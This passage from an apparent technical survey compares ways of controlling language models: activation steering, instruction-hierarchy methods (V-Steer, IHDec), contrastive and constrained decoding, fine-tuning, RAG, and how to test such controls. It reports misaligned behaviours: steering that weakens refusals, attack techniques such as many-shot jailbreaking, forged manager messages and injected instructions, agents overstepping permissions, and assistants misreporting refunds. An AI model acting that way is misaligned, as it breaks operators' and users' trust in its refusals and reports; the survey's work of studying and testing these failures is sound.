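Subbiah and colleagues tested how widely the method works by building vectors for 36 writing traits on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each vector, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

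Six traits were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. Rhyme, third-person narration, conditional sentences, question-and-answer structure, and the styles of a tweet and a screenplay were among the ten least effective in both. The successful traits tend to be common in the models' ordinary answers and to affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering applies the same vector at every token. Emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, while onomatopoeia worked very well in Llama but not in Qwen.

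The researchers then used the same vectors on 125 summarizing tasks and 100 email-writing tasks. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, which are usually impersonal. Second-person narration and a structure with headings transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became much stronger. The judge and the scoring scale changed between the two settings, which may account for part of the difference, but a stricter judge alone wouldn't explain why the tweet style became stronger.

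Poor transfer is also a problem for monitoring. If a vector captures how a trait appears in short answers to general questions, a monitor that uses it may miss the same trait in a summary or an email.

### Several vectors at once

A developer may want a model to be formal, concise and cautious at the same time. Subbiah and colleagues first combined vectors in pairs, using the original questions so that a change of task wouldn't affect the results. With a single vector, Qwen scored about 76 for the vector's trait and Llama about 72. The table shows each pair's average trait score and the coherence of the text.

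| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Added after removing their overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

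Every method reduced trait expression by at least 15 points. Only the two that scaled the vectors to equal length before averaging them kept the text above the coherence threshold of 75, and with those two, one trait often dominated.

With three or four vectors on the summarizing and email tasks, the traits became weaker still. With four, most methods failed to produce the traits or had the opposite of the intended effect. The text from the equal-length methods became more coherent as the number of vectors grew, probably because the steering became weaker. If *n* vectors of equal length point in unrelated directions, averaging them gives each trait 1/*n* of its original push, or a quarter with four vectors. Restoring the full push for all four would move the activations twice as far as a single vector does (√4 = 2), with a greater risk of damaging the text.

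Both models are small, and Subbiah and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently. They also couldn't tune every combination fully.

### Side effects

Steering damages text when it moves activations outside the range that the later layers handled in training. Weaker steering can also have unwanted effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, most of them forms of activation steering, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. It measured the intended effect as well as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often remained, but fluency and relevance declined more than with English prompts.

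Developers can't predict these effects just by comparing vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effects. Steering one behaviour can therefore change another even when their vectors point in nearly unrelated directions. The paper proposes a way to forecast which side effects will be strongest, so developers know what to test before deploying a vector.

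Some side effects of steering weaken a model's safety training. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) tests whether steering vectors made from such fine-tuning can have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

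They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on programming requests paired with insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 requests. They used the average difference in activations as the steering vector, adding it to the original model at four middle layers, with a strength of 3, while the model read the prompt and generated its first three tokens. The main measure was the share of harmful requests that received a harmful and reasonably coherent answer. The table shows the results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such requests, for this model and three others tested the same way.

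| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

In all four models, steering produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning it came from. But a strength of 3 adds three times the average change that fine-tuning made at those layers. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers was 0.32% at a strength of 1, 37.38% at 2.5 and 0% at 5. Only 4 of the 313 answers at a strength of 5 were coherent enough to count, so the 0% doesn't mean that the model was safe again.

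The experiment shows that a vector from one narrow subject can weaken refusals on many others. It is weaker evidence for emergent misalignment in the original sense, which concerns a model's answers to open-ended questions and can occur even while it refuses direct harmful requests. StrongREJECT consists of such requests, so it mainly measures whether the model still refuses.

The result also doesn't apply to every steering vector, since Cao and colleagues found no comparable effect with vectors made from fine-tuning on secure code. But they cite other studies in which vectors with harmless purposes made models easier to attack. In one, attacks succeeded more often on models steered to refuse fewer innocent requests or to keep to formats such as JSON. A developer who steers a model for style or format therefore has to repeat the model's safety tests with the vector in place, because tests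 without it don't cover the steered model.

### Strengthening the system prompt

Developers can also change a model's activations to make it prioritize the system prompt over the user. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this with V-Steer in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. V-Steer changes how much information the attention heads carry forward from each instruction, rather than adding a direction *d*.

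An attention head gives every earlier token *t* a weight *α*ₜ and combines the tokens' value vectors *v*ₜ, the lists of numbers that hold the information it can copy. V-Steer multiplies each value vector by a factor *m*ₜ:

$$\text{head output} = \sum_t \alpha_t \, m_t \, v_t$$

By default, V-Steer multiplies the stored value vectors for the system prompt's rule by 3.5 and those for the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a head gives a token in the rule a weight of 0.1 and a token in the user's instruction 0.4, their effective weights become 0.35 and 0.1. V-Steer makes this change only in heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the rule to the logit of the most likely first token. It edits the vectors once, after the model reads the prompt, so generation is almost as fast as before.

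V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% in one version of Geng and colleagues' test of contradictory format rules. The highest result was 92.0%, for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 4.9% without V-Steer. On IHEval, a broader test that includes conflicts with tool results and earlier messages, V-Steer raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 42.8% to 63.8%. Adding a prompt that explained the hierarchy raised it to 65.6%, about the same as the 65.2% achieved by a recent training method. V-Steer with this prompt also slightly outperformed the training method on two of three smaller models.

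These gains are large for a method that needs no training, although even in the best result the model still broke the system prompt's rule in 8% of conflicts. The gains also depend on finding the conflicting instructions. In the main tests on format rules, the software found them by matching known text, which a deployed system wouldn't have. A simpler version strengthens the entire system prompt and weakens the entire user message. It worked nearly as well in most of the format tests, but on IHEval it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score only to 46.6%.

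Weakening the whole user message also weakens the question the model has to answer. With the default factors, the simpler version reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Multiplying the user's value vectors by 0.75 instead of 0.25 kept the MMLU score at 64.2%, but compliance with the system prompt in the first format test was then 60.6%. Even the more precise version lowered Llama's scores on IHEval when the user's instructions agreed with the system prompt. The average fell by only 2 points, but the scores in the two safety categories fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points.

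V-Steer strengthens whichever text the operator marks and cannot determine which instruction should take priority. In another test, Zeng and colleagues put two conflicting rules in the user's message and attributed them to people of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern. When they used V-Steer to favour the lower-ranking person's rule, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the higher-ranking person's rule fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. Anyone who can edit the value vectors could weaken a system prompt in the same way.

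## Decoding methods: changing the probabilities of the next word

Decoding methods change the model's output logits just before the decoder picks a token. Unlike activation steering, they don't change the activations inside the network. Contrastive methods run the model with and without part of the context, then use the difference between the two sets of logits to make some tokens more or less likely. Constrained decoding rules some tokens out entirely.

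### Counting the document's evidence more than once

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for models that ignore the documents they receive. For every token, the software runs the model once with the document and once without it, and combines the logits:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with document}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{without document}}$$

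The constant *α* sets the strength, and *α* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a document reports a new fact that contradicts an old one the model learned in training, and the next token can only be the new fact or the old one.

| | Logit of the new fact | Logit of the old fact | Probability of the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5% |
| With the document | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
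| Context-aware, *α* = 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 68% |
| Context-aware, *α* = 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The document raises the log odds of the new fact by 2.5, from −3 to −0.5. Setting *α* to 1 adds the same change again, bringing them to +2. In the Bayesian terms used earlier for prompts, the method leaves the prior unchanged and weights the document's evidence by 1 + *α*.

The calculation does not depend on whether the document is true. If the old fact is right and the document is wrong, the method raises the probability of the wrong answer from 38% to 88%. One of the main tests, which uses the altered passages of Longpre and colleagues, rewards this, because a model scores only by giving the false name in the passage. With *α* = 1, the score of LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on this test. On the memo trap, with the instruction in place of the document, its score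 rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. On questions with unaltered passages, it rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, so the method also helped with true documents. But the score of FLAN-T5 11B, which had seen those questions in training, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

Most of the models Shi and colleagues tested had not been trained to follow instructions. Newer chat models usually repeat an answer that a document states directly, even a false one, so the method can help them less and harm them more. The method makes most sense when a trusted document, such as a notice that a library has removed a common function, contradicts an answer the model would otherwise give with high probability.

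*CoCoA* (2025) points out that a fixed *α* can also do harm when the document and the model agree. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 without the document and by 3 with it, because the passage also mentions other candidates. With *α* = 1, the lead shrinks to 1 and the answer's probability falls from 95% to 73%, even though both the model and the document supported it.

Later methods therefore vary the strength. AdaCAD recalculates *α* at each token from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This avoids most of the harm when the distributions are similar, but it can also set *α* too low. If *α* were equal to that divergence on a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 0.13 in the case in the table, and the new fact's probability would only reach 46%. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first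 predicts whether there is a conflict and uses ordinary decoding if there isn't. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises the earlier methods for always favouring the context, and proposes a more general formula that includes them as special cases. Even when a method detects a conflict, deciding which side is right takes information from outside the two distributions, such as how reliable the document collection is.

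### The same contrast for system prompts

Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, apply the idea to the instruction hierarchy. At each token, their software runs the model on the full context and on versions that hide the text of one or more roles. The more the next-token distribution changes when a role's text is missing, the more influence the method assigns to that role. If a lower-ranking role has more influence than a higher-ranking one, the software intervenes. When the user outweighs the system prompt, it computes

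$$\Delta = \log \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{user hidden})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{system prompt hidden})}, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z + \beta \times 0.97^{\,t} \times \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where *t* counts the tokens generated so far. Tokens that the system prompt favours gain, and tokens that the user's message favours lose. The strength *β* is 1,300 in the main tests. That sounds enormous, but the formula scales Δ to length 1 across the whole vocabulary, which for Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. Spread evenly, it would move each logit by only about 3.6.

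The push also fades, to 5% of its original strength by the hundredth token. It therefore has little direct effect on whether the model follows a rule that matters late in a long answer. Whether the model follows that rule depends on how the answer began. Liu and colleagues made the push fade because answers could otherwise drift to irrelevant topics.

Tests of the method used format rules from IHEval, in conversations of one or more turns. The table shows average accuracy when the user's instructions contradicted the system prompt and when they were consistent with it.

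| Model | Conflict, ordinary decoding | Conflict, IHDec | Agreement, ordinary decoding | Agreement, IHDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2% | 51.4% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.2% | 41.5% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8% | 42.8% | 85.2% | 80.4% |

The gains are substantial when instructions conflict, but the models still failed about half the time or more. According to the abstract, the decoding method outperforms training-based methods, which is true of the one compared on Llama. On Qwen3-8B, a method that trains the model to reason about which instruction ranks higher reached 49.7% when instructions conflicted and barely changed performance when they agreed.

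IHDec can also make a model perform worse when instructions don't conflict. In a test of resistance to injected instructions, it raised Llama's score from 29.2% to 53.8% under attack but lowered it from 62.3% to 54.3% when the instructions agreed. A likely reason is that a user's text can strongly influence an answer without making the model disobey the system prompt. A user's question, for example, should often shape an answer more than a formatting rule does. In the longer conversations that Liu and colleagues measured, the user's text had at least as much influence as the system prompt, on average, even in answers that followed the system prompt's rules. IHDec can therefore intervene when the user is doing nothing wrong. The best strength also seems to depend on the task, since the researchers used a *β* of 800 for conflicts with tool results and 300 for longer safety conversations.

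IHDec takes about twice as long per token as ordinary decoding and about 4.2 times as much arithmetic, because it runs several versions of the context at once. Peak memory rises by 6% at most. IHDec needs access to the logits and the ability to hide parts of the prompt from the network, which in practice limits it to open-weight models.

### How a schema becomes a mask

Constrained decoding is more widely available because several providers offer it as a setting. A developer supplies a formal description of the output, often a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a data record and the values each may take. For example, the schema for a shop's refund system might require a "decision" that is either "approve" or "deny" and an "amount" that is a whole number from 0 to 100.

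Before generation, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every valid string. It then uses the grammar to build an automaton, a program that tracks which rule the text has reached. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how this program works with the decoder to remove every token that would provably lead outside the grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) instead uses an incremental parser, which reads the unfinished output at each step and returns the tokens that may come next. The resulting list of permitted and forbidden tokens is called the mask. The software sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero probability and the permitted tokens share the full 100%.

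| Output so far | What the mask permits next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace |
| `{"decision": "` | The start of "approve" or "deny" |
| `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 8` | Another digit, or the closing brace |
| `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 80` | Only the closing brace, since another digit would exceed 100 |

The table leaves out optional spaces and treats each symbol as its own token, but a real token may combine a quotation mark, a comma and a space. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that software that handles this mismatch badly can lower accuracy significantly, because it interferes with how the model would normally split the text into tokens.

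How much constrained decoding slows generation also depends on the software. *XGrammar* (2024) checks in advance all the tokens whose validity doesn't depend on earlier text, and reports almost no slowdown. In the set-up of *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### What the guarantee covers

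With this schema, no completed output can contain an amount above $100. If the payment program accepts only that field, the mask enforces a spending limit. But the mask doesn't check whether the customer is owed anything. Although the shop's policy excludes opened headphones from returns, `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 80}` is still valid output for a customer who opened theirs. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) names "wrong answer, valid schema" as the failure to worry about in small models, because software that checks only the format will pass the answer on.

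A schema can even force an error. Suppose that under the shop's rules, this dispute should go to a human, and when the model reaches the decision field it assigns 60% to "escalate", 25% to "deny", 10% to "approve" and 5% to other tokens. If the schema allows only "deny" and "approve", the mask removes the right answer, and the probabilities become 71% for "deny" and 29% for "approve". Adding "escalate" to the schema makes the right decision possible, but doesn't ensure that the model outputs it.

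Providers also document exceptions to the guarantee that output will have the required form. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* explains that the older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also ensures that it matches the schema. The model may still refuse the request, and OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes code libraries that handle refusals separately. Another provider's guide, SubQ's *Structured outputs*, tells developers to check for refusals and for incomplete or truncated output before parsing the JSON, and to validate the result afterwards.

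Truncation is possible because the mask only ensures that the text so far could still become valid, not that the model reaches the closing brace before it runs out of tokens. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 mini returns incomplete response*, a user describes setting a strict schema and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The model used most of them on reasoning and web searches, and the response came back marked "incomplete".

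### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask allows any next word that can still lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to write that output. Suppose the model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and would then write a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. If a developer let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs, 0.9% of all attempts would be valid and start with A (0.90 × 0.01), and 9% would be valid and start with B (0.10 × 0.90). Only about 9% of the valid outputs would therefore start with A. With a mask, the model still starts with A 90% of the time and is then forced into an ending it would hardly ever have written.

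Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the exact correction. The probability of each next token should be proportional to

$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times c(\text{text so far} + \text{token})$$

where *c* is the chance that the model, left to itself, would finish with a valid string. They call it expected future grammaticality. In the example, *c* is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. Masking treats every *c* above zero as if it were 1.

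They show the effect by asking a model called Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without a grammar, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, but after a 0 it could only produce 00000, which breaks the instruction. Compliance fell to 30%, even though the outputs fit the grammar.

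Discarding invalid outputs and trying again avoids the distortion, but it takes about ten attempts per valid output in the A and B example and far more for a strict grammar. Park and colleagues propose a method called ASAp, which records after each sample how much probability led to invalid strings, lowers its estimates of *c* to match, and gradually approaches the right distribution. Its first sample is drawn as in ordinary masking, so a developer who needs only one output gains nothing. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample with a full SQL grammar, while the paper's own method, which trains a small corrector in advance, takes 3 to 4 seconds.

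*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to work well when the grammar restricts its output. On two language-processing tasks, its 1-billion-parameter model generated only one candidate for each answer but outperformed sampling methods that generate ten.

### Do format requirements make answers worse?

Tam and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to write in a format such as JSON. Many researchers blamed the mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the mask's effect from the prompt's by asking for a format with and without the mask. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 1.6.

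They conclude that the prompt causes most of the loss, which is true on average, but for some combinations the mask added almost as large a loss again. On mathematics problems in JSON, the mask increased the loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3-32B and from 11.9 to 22.8 points for SmolLM3-3B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach a more favourable conclusion, with a proof. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step *t* on the way to the right answer *Y*. Masking divides by each of these totals:

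$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \cdots \times Z_T}$$

Each *Z* is at most 1, so masking can't make the right answer less likely. The proof applies only if the schema permits the right answer, and the refund schema without "escalate" doesn't. The prompt and any prior reasoning must also stay the same, so the proof doesn't cover a mask that changes the reasoning.

This result is compatible with that of Park and colleagues because the two make different comparisons. Suppose that in the A and B example the right answers are the valid strings starting with B. Masking produces a right answer 10% of the time, slightly more often than free generation (9%), as the proof requires. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would produce one 91% of the time. Masking can therefore improve on free generation and still give far fewer right answers than the same model could.

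The two 2026 studies also count success differently. Nguyen and colleagues treat a right answer that the software can't extract as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues try to recover answers from badly formatted outputs. Masking increased the share of valid outputs in the latter's tests from 55.7% to 92.2%, so it would probably have looked beneficial under the stricter count. For a developer whose program has to read the output, the stricter count is the relevant one. (The remaining 7.8% is a reminder that masking doesn't always deliver valid output in practice. Truncation is one possible cause.)

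Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models and found that masking matched or beat free generation when the prompt and format stayed the same. The largest and most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that also ruled out impossible answers. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the schema allowed only four-letter answers. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's results on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

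Whether the grammar suits the task also matters. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raspanti and colleagues in which masking improved translation of text into formal logic by preventing malformed output. For programming, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints aligned with the target code help small models more than large ones.

Some newer commercial models lose little or nothing from a required format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did about as well or better with JSON as without it, whether or not a mask enforced it. GPT-5.4-nano also handled JSON well, but an XML grammar cut its accuracy on mathematics by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. With the same prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano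 scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output focused on JSON.

For models that do lose accuracy, the most reliable remedy is to let them reason before the format applies. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the method used roughly twice as many tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) similarly has a model write a free draft, then generate the final answer under the mask. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of GSM8K answers that were both correct and valid from 15.24% to 39.0%.

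*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both steps in one pass and adds only 5 to 20 tokens. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and the mask applies from then on. If the trigger comes too early, it cuts the reasoning short, which lowered results on GSM8K by more than 30%. The best version used the model's normal end-of-answer token as the trigger, so the mask applied only after the model had finished reasoning.

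## Comparing the controls and testing whether one is reliable enough

Most tests cover only one kind of control. For example, V-Steer and IHDec both raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the system prompt, but in different tests, so their scores don't show which method works better. A few studies apply several controls to the same behaviour and score the results the same way.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same behaviour

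Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 could include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting tests, another language model wrote a short prompt for each concept. Fine-tuning and most of the steering methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (*C*), how well it addressed the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*), or zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2 for both instruction and fluency scores 0 if it leaves out the concept and 1.5 if it includes it only partly.

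| Control | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning a small edit to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning small add-on matrices (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering with a trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with a difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

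The figures are averages over two layers of each model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many candidate directions, and researchers pick one that seems to match the concept.

On the smaller model, the best kind of fine-tuning did as well as prompting. On the larger one, prompting's score rose by half and was clearly the highest, while the standard steering recipe didn't improve. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which would help a prompt but not a steering vector. Prompting still scored only 1.07 out of 2, which is far from dependable. The test also suited prompts, because nothing in the instructions contradicted them.

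Later work narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by using supervision to choose and label the directions. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's pattern, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

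That advantage shrinks when a test includes side effects. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that every form of activation steering with a stronger intended effect than prompting also caused more damage overall. On the smaller Gemma model, the imitation method raised the concept rating by 1.31 points and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48. A prompt raised the rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, while LoRA raised the rating by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.30. The overall damage score gives equal weight to eleven measures, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them could reasonably rank the methods differently.

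How exact the requirement is also affects the comparison. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets each target at three levels. For autonomy, for example, the model had to express autonomy at the broadest level, describe its choices as its own at the next, and use the word "self-authored" at the most exact. On Gemma 2 9B, a plain prompt scored about 3 out of 4 at every level. Steering with a difference of means matched it at the broadest level, with 3.00, but scored only 0.09 at the most exact. (These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives slightly different ones that show the same collapse.) A steering vector trained on the examples fell less, from 3.02 to 1.92. Many developer rules are exact, such as a required disclaimer or a forbidden word, and for those the simpler difference-of-means vectors were nearly useless.

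*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two controls on 50 behaviours with Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
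| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the biography and vocabulary needed to imitate a particular person. A prompt that names Marie Curie cues the model to use what it learned about her in training. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

Steering had a narrow lead on personality traits, but its answers were less relevant and less coherent. Across all the behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. Some of that damage may come from the very strong settings that Bas and Novak included in their search, so a carefully tuned vector might do less harm.

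### Retrieval or fine-tuning for new facts

Steering can't teach a model new facts, so the choice there is mainly between RAG and fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on over 10,000 multiple-choice questions built from Wikipedia's descriptions of events in 2024. The events happened after the models were trained. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

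Mistral 7B scored 27.6% unaided and 32.0% after further training on the articles. It scored 65.4% with RAG and 81.3% after fine-tuning on questions and answers about the events. The scores ranked in the same order for both Llama 2 models.

The gap between RAG and question-and-answer training is less informative than it looks because the fine-tuned models had practised this exact kind of test. The researchers replaced their usual output with a classifier that could only choose among the four options. The training questions also came from the same event descriptions as the test questions, although a different model wrote them. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned patterns in how the options were written. A shop assistant, by contrast, has to write its own answers to questions that nobody prepared. The weak result from training on the articles alone is more relevant to a developer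 who wants to fine-tune a model on a folder of documents.

Other studies suggest that the form of the training text matters. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reviews earlier work that found models learn new information better from varied paraphrases. It also describes a group that saw only limited learning after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, some of them about recent news. Another group it reviews found that fine-tuning and RAG worked better together than separately.

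The best choice may be different when the model has to learn how something behaves. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) compared fine-tuning and RAG for predicting how an environment will change after an action. Fine-tuning did better than RAG with only minor exceptions, but it needed more data. Combining the two did best. Many of RAG's errors came from the search, so a better search could narrow the gap.

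For facts that change often, RAG has practical advantages that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) used RAG for a catalogue of live events because the researchers could update the catalogue without retraining the model and could inspect the search results. With fine-tuning, they couldn't have separated the new facts from the rest of the model's knowledge.

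### What fine-tuning can and cannot guarantee

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects are present in every conversation. Neither users nor compaction can remove them. In the log-odds equation for examples and steering, fine-tuning changes the prior *b*, whereas a prompt adds evidence that may not outweigh the prior.

Fine-tuning can't rule out an output, because the new weights still produce finite logits. Enough contrary text in the context can outweigh the new prior, as in many-shot jailbreaking. Fine-tuning can also teach something the developer didn't intend, as when training Mistral 7B to abstain made it abstain less.

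*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models applied an implanted fact in related situations and kept to it when challenged. Prompting and direct edits to the weights had only shallow effects. Training on many artificial documents consistent with the fact often worked, but the results were brittle when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A developer therefore has to test a fine-tuned model in the same way as a prompted one.

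The table compares the controls. The column on guarantees assumes that the surrounding software works correctly.

| Control | What it changes | What it guarantees | Typical failure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The context | The model receives the rule, as long as the software keeps it there | A user's message, the task or a strong prior outweighs the rule | Any text interface |
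| RAG | The context | The model receives only documents that the search may return | The search misses the evidence, or the model misreads or ignores it | A text interface and a search system |
| Activation steering | The activations | The software applies the vector to every input | The effect is weak or reversed on some inputs, or the text gets worse | The weights, or a steering feature from the provider |
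| Contrastive decoding | The logits, using further runs with part of the context hidden | The chosen part of the context gets extra weight | It strengthens a false document, or intervenes when nothing is wrong | The logits and several runs per token |
| Constrained decoding | The logits of forbidden tokens | Completed output fits the schema | The content is wrong, or the output stops early | The logits, or a provider's setting |
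| Fine-tuning | The weights | The change is present in every conversation | The model learns an unintended habit, or its new facts go out of date | The weights, or a provider's training service |
| Permission check in code | Which actions the system carries out | No action that fails the check gets through | The code doesn't cover a case, or it blocks legitimate work | The software that carries out the actions |

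### Testing a control

For every row except the last and the schema part of constrained decoding, a developer can only estimate how often the control works. This takes a requirement that someone can check, such as "no order receives more than $100 in refunds without a staff member's approval," rather than "the assistant handles refunds sensibly." The test should use the payment log rather than the conversation, because an assistant can write that it has refunded $140 when it hasn't, or issue the refund without mentioning it.

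The inputs should include ordinary requests, ideally from past conversations, and difficult ones. For refunds, the difficult ones might include an order with several faulty items, a customer who asks five times, a forged message from a manager, and a conversation long enough to trigger compaction. AuthorizationBench suggests including cases without any attack, since agents also overstepped when the permitted route took longer. The developer should report ordinary and difficult cases separately, because a combined failure rate depends on how many of each the tester included.

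A prompt can also fit the test too closely. If a developer rewords it after each failure and reruns the same cases, the prompt will eventually pass them but may still fail on others. Wu and colleagues avoided this in AxBench by using half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) illustrates the size of the problem with instructions Yan wrote for a model that sorts software tools by what they can do. The model's labels exactly matched human labels for 69.0% of 100 new tools. Including the 20 tools Yan had used to refine the instructions raised the figure to 72.5%, which implies about 18 matches among those 20.

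Repeated runs, such as the five per conflict in IH-Benchmark, show whether the model behaves consistently on the same input, but they are a poor substitute for new inputs.

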